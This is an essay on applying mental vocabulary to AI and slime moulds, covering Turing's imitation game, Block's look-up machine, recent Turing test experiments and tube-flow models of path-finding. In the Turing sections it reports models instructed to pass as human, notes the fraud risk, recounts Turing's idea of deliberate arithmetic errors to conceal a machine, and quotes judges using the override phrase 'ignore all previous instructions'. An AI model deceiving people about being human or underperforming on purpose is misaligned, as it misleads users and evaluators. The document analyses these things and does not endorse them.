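# What it means to say a machine thinks, and when an AI system should cause concern

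## Mental words, definitions and kinds of threshold

Researchers publish sentences much like "The slime mould plans a route to its food" and "The language model plans its answer before it writes the first word." A researcher who writes the first may mean only that the slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain or nerves, ends up stretched along a short path between two pieces of food, as it does in laboratory mazes. A researcher who writes the second may mean only that the model, a neural network trained to predict text, produces answers in good order. In this weak sense, a river also plans, because it ends up following a route to the sea. Either researcher may instead be making a much stronger claim, that the system represents a future result and takes its present steps because of that result.

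Words such as "think", "understand", "decide" and "plan" come from descriptions of people, but scientists have long applied them to animals and machines too. This usage now has practical consequences, because companies and legislators have begun to set duties that depend on what AI systems can do. A threshold of concern is a stated level of some measured property at which people should act differently, for instance by delaying a release or adding safeguards. If the property is "planning", someone has to define what counts as planning before anyone can tell whether a system has reached the threshold.

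### Definitions by procedure

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a remedy for unclear terms. Einstein's work on relativity had shown that physicists called distant events "simultaneous" without any procedure for checking whether they were. Bridgman concluded that a concept means no more than the operations a scientist carries out in applying it. Length, on this view, is whatever a person finds by laying a rod end to end and counting. He accepted the awkward consequence that an astronomer who calculates a distance from angles and light is strictly measuring a different quantity with the same name, because the operations are different.

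Later scientists kept a milder version. An operational definition specifies the procedure and the result that decide whether a word applies. Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines think with a conversation game is similar. A rough definition of "plans" might count a system as planning if it goes straight to a route that works when its usual one is closed and it has had no chance to try the alternatives. Anyone can run this test on a crow or a program and get an answer. But Bridgman's warning still applies. If a biologist uses a maze and an engineer uses a written puzzle, two passes do not amount to a single finding about "planning".

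Such definitions have two standard failures. One is that a system can pass the test without having the property. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) gives the extreme case of an enormous look-up table that pairs every possible input with a sensible reply. Nobody could build one, but it would pass any test made of conversation alone by only retrieving entries. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, presents a real case as a cautionary tale. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended movements of the person asking.

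A system can also have the property and fail the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. The gap can be wide in language models. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that systems able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also asserted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, cites evidence that models fail tasks even when their internal states encode the information they need. How much a failure proves therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a system's best performance. For a threshold of concern, missing a capability is often worse than wrongly detecting one, because a system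 that fails in testing but succeeds in use may reach the public without the safeguards it needs.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property in its name. Because nobody knows the true amount of "understanding" in a subject, they check whether scores stay stable under irrelevant changes, such as new wording, and whether they predict success on other tasks that require the same property. AI research has an uneven record on construct validity. According to Nguyen, early researchers had no agreed definition of intelligence, so they defined it in practice as particular capabilities, such as problem-solving and language use, and what counted as intelligence shifted as programs succeeded. One collection lists about seventy definitions. Mitchell contends in the Quanta Magazine interview that the field still lacks adequate methods for measuring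 machine cognition, and she looks to the methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

### Words without a test

Loose use means applying a mental word to a system without stating what observation would show the description to be false. In a classic complaint from inside AI, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) objected to researchers giving programs and data structures names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. The habit came from ordinary programming, where McDermott granted that naming parts by their purpose is useful (the passage is reproduced in *Danger of suggestive terminology*). A routine named SORT either sorts or has a bug, but UNDERSTAND names what the researcher hopes the routine will turn out to do. A researcher who gives that name to the main loop of his program is, in McDermott's words, begging the question "until proven innocent" (quoted in *Wishful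 mnemonics*, 2023), and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else.

McDermott's remedy was to call the loop G0034 and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* retells his companion example, a diagram in which a node labeled HAPPINESS connects to one labeled STATE-OF-MIND. If G1073 replaces the second label, the program appears to know nothing about happiness. All the knowledge came from the reader's understanding of the English words.

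Nobody labels the inner parts of a language model by hand in this way. Training sets billions of numbers, and people add mental words later, when they describe the results. The renaming test still works on those descriptions. A tester can rewrite "the model plans its answer" as "the model G0034s its answer", list what the experimenters observed, and see whether a reader who has only that list would choose the word "plans".

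LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) develop the complaint further in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is ordinary. They call it strategic when a term has a rich everyday meaning for the public and a narrow technical one for specialists, and speakers benefit from having both. They coin "glosslighting" for evoking the familiar meaning while keeping the technical one to fall back on when someone objects.

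One of the clearest cases LaCroix and colleagues give is "chain of thought", the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised the method, left open whether the network was really reasoning, but their paper's title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". In another case, Google describes AI agents as showing "reasoning, planning, and memory", whereas LaCroix and colleagues describe the underlying software as a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores intermediate states and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. They do not accuse every speaker of deceit. But a laboratory that borrows an everyday word when it could have coined a new one can foresee how outsiders will understand it, and they hold the laboratory responsible for that even if it adds scare quotes or footnotes.

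The argument rests more on chosen examples and headlines than on measurements of what readers take the words to mean. It has some experimental support. Freire and colleagues report Petersen and Almor's finding that people divide the blame for harm between an AI system and its makers differently when a text presents the system as an agent than when it presents it as an instrument. The argument cannot establish that the everyday word is wrong. The title of the paper by Wei and colleagues claimed more than its text did, but whether models reason is a separate question, and the answer depends on the test.

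### The case for shorthand

People who use mental words for machines can fairly reply that they have few others. *Mind The Gap* (2026), on the law of AI agents, points out that policymakers who want to describe what such a system does have only a vocabulary developed for humans and animals. Courts already assess human decision-makers by the quality of their "reasoning", so it is easy to apply the word to a machine. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and Egede, 2025) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that all language is fundamentally human, so there is no obvious way to mark off the part that is humanlike.

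The proposed replacements bring assumptions of their own, and can beg the question as easily as UNDERSTAND did. Critics of the word "hallucination", for a model's false statements, have suggested "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit", but Freire and colleagues observe that each of these is a metaphor too. LaCroix and colleagues offer researchers a table of translations. They translate "scheming" as goal-conditioned text, which still assumes a goal, and "reasoning" partly as heuristic search, which AI textbooks have long taught as a way of solving problems and making plans. Under "introspection", they deny that a model has access to its own internal states, which is a question for experiments to decide.

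Mental shorthand also helps with prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. A person playing against a chess program does better by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits, and can do so without taking a view on what the program really is. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes a little further. It defends attributing some mental states to language models, provided that the attributions are metaphysically undemanding, and finds that the standard debunking arguments tend to assume their conclusions.

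Emily Bender and Nanna Inie disagree, and in Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* they ask writers to rephrase mental terms deliberately, even when the result feels awkward. They argue that people learn habits of speech from one another and can learn new ones. Freire and colleagues instead accept mental terms as useful shorthand, provided that the writer makes their scope explicit and separates comparisons of function from claims about underlying capacities.

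That condition is the more workable of the two, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the old attempts to teach apes language, gives a good example of how to meet it. To deceive, an agent must mislead another with false information while privately holding an accurate picture of the facts. Experimenters who can establish only the false information should be cautious about using the word. The distinction between what an agent conveys and what it privately holds also matters, with higher stakes, when investigators grade their evidence about what an AI system intended in a real incident.

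### Four distinctions

**Behaviour and mechanism.** *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* separates understanding as reliability, where one party can count on another to respond in the right way, from understanding as representation, where the words must produce the right kind of internal state. The look-up table understands only in the reliability sense. Nguyen adds stricter views, which also require internal states to connect to perception and action. For some dangers, only behaviour matters. A table that printed working instructions for a weapon would be as dangerous as a chemist who understood them. Mechanism matters when someone needs to predict what a system will do in untested conditions.

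**Capability and propensity.** A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. A propensity is what it tends to do unprompted in a given setting. A locksmith can open the neighbours' doors and does not. The two call for different mathematics. In a standard capability model the chance of success depends on the gap between a system's ability θ and the difficulty b of the item:

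P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

More ability never lowers the score, but a stronger tendency can, since an adviser can be too cautious as well as too rash. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore develops a "bilogistic" model, in which each item has a lower and an upper bound and success is likely when the system's tendency falls between them. If the upper bound is infinite, the model reduces to the ordinary capability curve. This first study covered only four traits: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge).

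*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the list and uses system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to shift the model's behavior along a scale from −3 to +3. These measurements show how far instructions can move a model. Its behavior without them has to be measured separately, and the result holds only for the settings tested. Testers can also overturn evidence that a system lacks a capability by finding a better prompt or a better harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts.

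**Thinking and conscious experience.** People tend to sort mental capacities along two dimensions, agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (pain, pleasure, hunger). A system could rank high on one and have none of the other. Freire and colleagues cite the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which predates the present generation of models. In it, 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70% that they would exist by 2100. There is no generally accepted theory of consciousness to check either group's answers against. None of this is evidence for or against planning in a machine, because the definition of planning sketched above does not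 refer to what planning feels like.

**Danger and moral status.** Concern about an AI system may be about harm it could do to people or harm people could do to it. Either concern can arise without the other. A computer virus can wreck a hospital's records and nobody owes it kindness, while a laboratory mouse may have a strong moral claim and threaten no one. A threshold for moral status would need evidence about experience or welfare, which tests of reasoning do not supply. The cases that follow deal with danger, including what a system may do and what level of which property should make people act.

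### The same systems under different words

Specialists still describe AI systems in incompatible terms, and Nguyen lists several of their public verdicts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that today's language models are intelligent, understand language and can have experiences in the way humans do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that current systems are not as smart as a house cat because they plan and reason poorly and do not understand the world. A team that studied GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, thought one could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence. Other critics judge intelligence by how efficiently a system uses its resources, and see little reason to expect intelligence in very large models trained to do well on benchmarks.

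Mitchell's position shows that people can agree on many of the facts and still have such a dispute. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she lists AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but denies that appearing to understand language amounts to understanding it as humans do. In the 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, she describes an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. Hinton could accept every achievement she lists and still use his own verb for what these systems do.

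Nguyen concludes that these debates come less from disagreement about the facts than from different assumptions about what understanding requires, and suggests that separate words for each facet of intelligence would clarify many of them. That seems right for how Mitchell and Hinton use "understand". It is less convincing for LeCun's remark about planning, because we can test whether a system finds a detour when someone blocks its usual route. Nguyen accepts that clearer terms cannot decide whether AI systems reason or generalise, and that this takes experiment and theory.

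## Turing's conversation test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing raised the question "Can machines think?" and, within a paragraph, replaced it with a closely related question that an experiment could answer. He rejected the usual first step, defining "machine" and "think" by how people normally use the words, because the answer would then come from something like an opinion poll. Turing called that absurd, since a poll measures how people talk and not what a machine does.

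### The imitation game

In Turing's game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help, though she gains little by typing that she is the woman, because the man can type the same. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

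Typing hides voice and appearance, and the questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he suggested that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

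Turing conceded that the game puts machines at a disadvantage, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that it would lose. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. A loss is therefore weaker evidence about whether a machine thinks than a win is.

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt and knew that it had done so. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a poem or has learned it by rote. He thought most people who shared Jefferson's doubts would drop them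 if a machine could explain why "a spring day" would not do in Shakespeare's line about a summer's day.

### Turing's forecasts

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. It would fool at least three interrogators in ten. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a prediction, not the pass mark. Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator is wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

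Although Turing refused to let a poll decide whether machines can think, he believed that by the end of the twentieth century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that a person could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That change could happen because machines had improved or because people had come to use a convenient word loosely, and it would be impossible to tell which from usage alone. Among specialists, saying that machines "understand" still invites contradiction, as the dispute between Hinton and Mitchell shows.

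### Block's machine

A machine might also win without thinking at all. In his reply to Jefferson, Turing mentioned a device that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and assumed that nothing so simple could get through an oral examination. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a recording that could, which is a form of the look-up table mentioned earlier:

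1. Consider every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences is finite, though enormous.
2. A team of programmers picks out every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep that party convincing, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. They store all these conversations on tape.
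4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block's machine passes because its programmers have already stored a sensible reply to anything the interrogator could type. The same method works for a longer test if the tape is longer. The machine only matches the interrogator's words to a stored conversation and copies out the next reply, so Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

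Block attacked a careful version of Turing's idea that defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He left human judges out of the definition because simple programs can fool them and they may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. His machine, which retrieves its replies from a tape, has this capacity but no intelligence, so the definition fails. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every possible conversation while only one was intelligent, because their internal processes differed. On his view, Martians with quite different internal workings from ours could be intelligent, and he excludes only certain kinds of process, such as this kind of retrieval.

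An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates its size. He assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and about a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition fails if it is wrong in any logically possible case, whether or not anyone could build the example. A defender could add that the system must reply sensibly without an impossibly large search, but would then concede Block's point, because the new definition refers to the internal process. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, instead traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour.

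The physical objection barely weakens Block's claim about definitions, but it matters to anyone who uses the test as evidence. Even in a short test, a real machine that keeps up a sensible conversation must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up the whole exchange. By Block's figures, a conversation of eight one-sentence messages has 10¹²⁰ possible versions, compared with a usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.

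The more compact process could still be unimpressive. Block suggests that a small table plus some tricks might do as well as most people, because people get bored and wander off the subject. He takes the tricks from ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA looks for keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" triggers a stock question about fathers. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

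### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) used ELIZA as a baseline when they tested modern systems in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their first results in 2025, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in May 2026.

The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and chatted for up to five minutes before judging which was the person. The software delayed the machine's replies to imitate typing. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

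OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, both language models, each played under two sets of instructions. The minimal instructions said that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the rules and some recent news. The persona instructions added that the model should act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, received only the minimal instructions. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human instead of the real person, so random guessing would give 50%.

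| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times in four. A result near 50% would be weaker evidence, because random guessing would also produce it. Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they must have been paying some attention rather than just guessing.

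The results also show that Turing's numerical forecast was modest. With both groups combined, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fooled more than 30% of interrogators even under the minimal instructions. Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA came within three percentage points of that figure using keyword rules.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona instructions, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Even with the extra time, interrogators did no better than chance against either language model.

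### Other tests and what judges look for

Machines did worse in older tests. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of earlier language models in which interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time. *Who are you?* describes a much larger game, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games with a bot.

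One could object that the American result owes much to the persona the researchers supplied. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. A later experiment casts some doubt on this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own role instructions. They then ran the test in Finnish, where they expected the machine to fail because training data contain less Finnish and everyday speech differs markedly from the formal language.

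The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The software helped the machine by instructing it to match the length of the human's reply. Because there were only 36 games, the judges' true success rate could still be nearly two in three. The result is good evidence that judges find the task hard, but weaker evidence that they cannot do it at all.

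Judges in both countries often relied on writing style. In Finland this hurt their accuracy more than it helped, because they took colloquial spelling as a sign of a person and the model could also produce it. Questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models worked better. The American judges likewise did best when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did so. Most made small talk, and only 12% of games included the kind of questions about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined.

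Some interrogators treated ignorance as evidence that a witness was human, and this was one of the more reliable clues. Several judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which explains how a machine can beat a person at it. The test's validity as a measure of intelligence is therefore doubtful.

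Segersven and Henttonen partly defend the imitation game. They treat it as a test of whether an outsider can pass as a member of a particular community, and argue that critics such as Block and John Searle, who dismissed a pass as surface mimicry, underrate how much competence fluent conversation takes. The game can also expose specific gaps in that competence. They describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

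### What a pass predicts

A pass is most informative about situations that resemble the test. Strangers who exchange short text messages with a suitably instructed model will often take it for a person. This matters for fraud, and Bergen mentions people who would like to use bots to obtain others' social security numbers. The laboratory figures may understate the problem, because the interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and their only task was to identify it. Someone who receives a message from a supposed bank employee has no such warning. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made interrogators more accurate.

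To commit fraud, however, a machine with a false identity must also win the victim's trust and get them to act, perhaps over several weeks. The experiments measured neither ability. They also tested what the models could do, rather than what they tend to do. The models posed as people because they were instructed to, and Jones and Bergen expect that a model with no instructions would fail simply by admitting that it is an AI.

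The win rates are weak evidence of whether a system can carry out a long task. A witness in these games writes a few short messages and never has to use a tool, recover from a mistake or pursue a goal through hundreds of steps. GPT-4o can write working computer programs, yet it did no better than ELIZA, which can do little more than rearrange the interrogator's sentences. GPT-5 finished only slightly ahead of the older LLaMa.

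Other dangers can be present whether a system passes or fails. A program can find security flaws in a bank's software without being able to make small talk, and an interrogator might identify it as a machine within a minute. If a regulator had adopted the test as a general threshold of concern and used the undergraduates as judges, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the threshold with the slang-using persona but not with the minimal instructions. Its ability to write code or answer questions about chemistry would have been the same in both cases.

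## The slime mould in the maze

A slime mould can't talk, so when a biologist writes that one decides or anticipates, the only evidence is where it moves and what shape it takes. But it is simple enough that researchers have written equations for part of its mechanism, and can therefore check how much of its behaviour has to be described in mental terms.

The species in most of the experiments is *Physarum polycephalum*. In its feeding stage it is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it can cover 900 square centimetres, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of research on its abilities. It crawls at up to 5 centimetres an hour, eating bacteria and yeasts. The cell forms a network of tubes behind its advancing edge, and fibres like those in human muscle drive fluid back and forth through them. Food makes the nearest part of the cell pulse faster and soften,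 so fluid flows towards it. Bright light and some salts make the cell stiffen, which keeps fluid away. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* attributes the organism's problem-solving to changes in these pulses.

### Four experiments

*Intelligence*, a short report in Nature by Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), describes the best-known experiment. The team spread pieces of mould through a small maze, where the pieces merged into one cell that filled every corridor. They then put food at two points connected by four possible routes. Over several hours the mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, until a single tube ran along the shortest one. Reid quotes their conclusion that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence".

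The mould lay in every corridor at the start, so it only had to withdraw from the longer routes. It never had to search for the food or choose a turning in advance.

In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, Tero and eight co-authors (2010) set a harder task. They put 36 pieces of food on a plate at the positions of cities around Tokyo, and a small mould at Tokyo itself. Over 26 hours it spread across the plate and then thinned out into a network of tubes linking the food. In some runs, the researchers used light, which the mould avoids, to represent mountains and water.

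The experimenters compared the results with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every city. The real rail network was about 1.8 times as long as this minimum, and 21 mould networks averaged 1.75 times. Journeys between cities were equally short on both, at 85% of the average distance along the minimum tree. The railway withstood damage better. Only 4% of single breaks would cut off part of it, compared with 14% for mould networks grown under the lights and 20% for those grown without them. The experimenters had also already chosen the sites for the mould to connect.

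Saigusa and colleagues (2008) exposed the mould to short spells of cold, dry air, which slow it down, at regular intervals, for instance once an hour. After three spells, it slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the air had not changed. When no more spells came, it returned to its normal speed. A single new spell, even six hours later, made it slow down again when the next one would have been due. Reid suggests that the mould may keep time with its own internal pulses, though nobody has tested this. A swing keeps its rhythm for a while after the pushing stops, and a similar mechanism could make the mould slow down without it having any picture of the coming cold.

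Reid and colleagues (2012) studied memory in slime moulds. A crawling mould leaves a trail of slime and usually avoids places where it meets one, so the trail serves as a record, outside the cell, of where the mould has been. The researchers put a U-shaped barrier between the mould and a source of glucose, so that the direct route led into a trap. On some plates they first coated the whole surface with slime, which hid the mould's own trail. Moulds that could detect their own trails got round the barrier much more efficiently than those that couldn't.

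### The tube model

The maze result does not require a map of the maze. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, reproduced it with a network of tubes that widen or shrink according to the flow inside them. The flow Q through a tube depends on its conductivity D (how easily fluid passes), its length L and the pressures p₁ and p₂ at its two ends:

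Q = D × (p₁ − p₂) / L

A tube with a strong flow widens, and one with a weak flow shrinks. In the simplest version of the model, in suitable units, conductivity changes at the rate

dD/dt = Q − D

where Q is the size of the flow in either direction. At any moment, one food source pushes fluid into the network and the other takes it in, and the total flow stays constant.

Suppose that two tubes, of lengths 1 and 2, connect the same two food sources. The total flow is 1, and both tubes start with a conductivity of 1. Because both have the same pressure difference, the flow divides in proportion to D/L, which is 1 for the short tube and 1/2 for the long one. The short tube therefore carries 2/3 of the flow and the long tube 1/3. Both flows are smaller than the tubes' conductivities, so both tubes shrink, the short one at a rate of 1/3 and the long one at 2/3. After half a unit of time, their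 conductivities are about 0.83 and 0.67. Repeating the calculation in half-unit steps gives these values:

| Time | Short tube: conductivity | Long tube: conductivity | Short tube: flow | Long tube: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
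| 3 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

By time 1.5 the flow in the short tube exceeds its conductivity, so the tube starts to grow again, while the long tube keeps shrinking. The short tube's conductivity approaches 1 and the long tube's approaches 0.

Dividing the second equation by D shows why the shorter tube always outlasts the longer one. Each tube's proportional rate of growth is (p₁ − p₂)/L − 1, which is higher for the shorter tube at every moment. Starting out much wider only delays the long tube's disappearance. Dead ends carry no flow, so they disappear first.

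*Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (2011) proves that, in a network of any shape, the flow converges on the shortest path between the two food sources, provided that only one path is shortest. *Two Results on Slime Mold Computations* (2017) shows that the same dynamics solve a wide class of linear programs, which are problems of minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Businesses use linear programs to schedule production. The ability to solve them follows from the equations, so a set of ordinary pipes that widened in the same way would have it too.

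The guarantee holds only if growth is directly proportional to flow. Tero and colleagues also let growth depend on Q^μ, where μ sets how sharply a tube responds to flow. Both tubes survive if μ is less than 1, while only one survives if μ is greater than 1, but the starting widths can determine which. With μ = 2 in the example above, the long tube survives if it starts with more than four times the conductivity of the short one.

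Tero and colleagues had only qualitative evidence about how real tubes grow, and they considered an S-shaped response more realistic than any of these. The proof therefore applies to an idealised mould. *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics* (2020) cautions that such equations capture, at best, parts of the organism's behaviour. But with an S-shaped response and well-chosen settings, the model in the Tokyo study produced networks that were more resilient for their length than either the mould's or the railway's.

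### Which words fit

It is fair to say that the slime mould "finds the shortest path" through the maze, if "finds" means only that it ends up there. Planning, in the strong sense, also requires representing a future result. The tube model contains only the fixed length of each tube and the present pressures, flows and conductivities, none of which represents the finished route or any later time. Since the model reproduces the maze result without such a representation, the result is no reason to say that the mould plans.

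This does not prove that the mould cannot plan. The model leaves out most of the cell, and the cold-air experiment shows that the mould retains some trace of past timing. But stronger evidence of planning would have to come from a different kind of experiment, such as those where birds and apes prepare for a need they do not yet have.

Some specialists agree on what the mould does but disagree about whether it computes. *On Having No Head* presents the mould's maze-solving as an example of decision-making and computation, whereas *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics* adopts a definition under which the mould does not compute.

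"Decides" is easier to check, because *Decision Making in Plants* (Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2023) gives a two-part definition. An organism makes a decision when it chooses between alternative courses of action and bases that choice on an evaluation of them using information, rather than choosing at random.

The mould's choices between foods meet both parts, because it had real alternatives and what it had found affected what it did next. Reid describes an experiment that offered it rich food under bright light and poorer food in the dark. It took the poorer food unless the food in the light was at least five times as concentrated. In another experiment, a mould could extend into two strips with different amounts of food along them. The researchers compared its behaviour with ten rules. A moderately complex rule matched best, in which the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to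 the number of rewards already found there.

The maze is a harder case. Withdrawing from a corridor could count as selecting a course of action, but it is less clear that anything evaluates the alternatives. In the two-tube example, the flow that reflects a tube's length also widens the tube. A river that splits into two channels and deepens the one with the stronger current would seem to decide in the same way.

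Lee and colleagues can exclude the river because they require control mechanisms that measure conditions and regulate whatever produces the behaviour. The bacterium *E. coli* has them. It repeatedly measures a chemical's concentration, and the results determine whether it keeps swimming or tumbles to face a new direction. The mould has receptors for food and light that change how the cell pulses, so "decides" fits when it chooses between foods. The tube model has no separate control mechanism, so the maze result alone does not justify saying that the mould decides.

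A stricter critic could say that a decision requires conscious deliberation. Lee and colleagues reply that this would also exclude the unconscious decisions psychologists routinely attribute to people. They leave open whether a decision requires an internal representation, and note that many researchers no longer assume that cognition requires one.

### Learning in moulds and plants

Whether the mould learns depends heavily on the definition of learning. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines it as any change in a system's internal state after a stimulus that appropriately changes its response to the same stimulus. By this standard, the mould learns. In one experiment, it had to cross a bridge containing quinine, which repels it, to reach food. Over five days it gradually stopped avoiding the quinine, but it still avoided caffeine, so it had not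 just become tired or less sensitive in general.

This kind of learning, called habituation, may need only a very simple mechanism. A later study found that moulds accustomed to salt had absorbed it and carried it around the cell, so the "memory" may be the salt itself. But another group found that repeated exposure made moulds avoid salt more, not less.

Associative learning is more demanding, because the learner has to learn that one event signals another, as a bell signalled food to Pavlov's dogs. Reid found only one published claim of this in *Physarum*. The researchers paired food with cold, and the trained moulds moved towards the cold. But the researchers conceded that there were simpler explanations. Cold changes how fast a mould moves and absorbs chemicals, and the moulds may only have become used to it.

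Lee and colleagues similarly argue that pea plants meet their definition of deciding. In one experiment they cite, researchers split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and fluctuating in the other. The plants favoured the fluctuating pot when the average was too low for their needs, and the steady pot when it was sufficient. The theory of risk-taking in animals predicts the same pattern, because a gamble makes sense when the safe option is not enough to live on.

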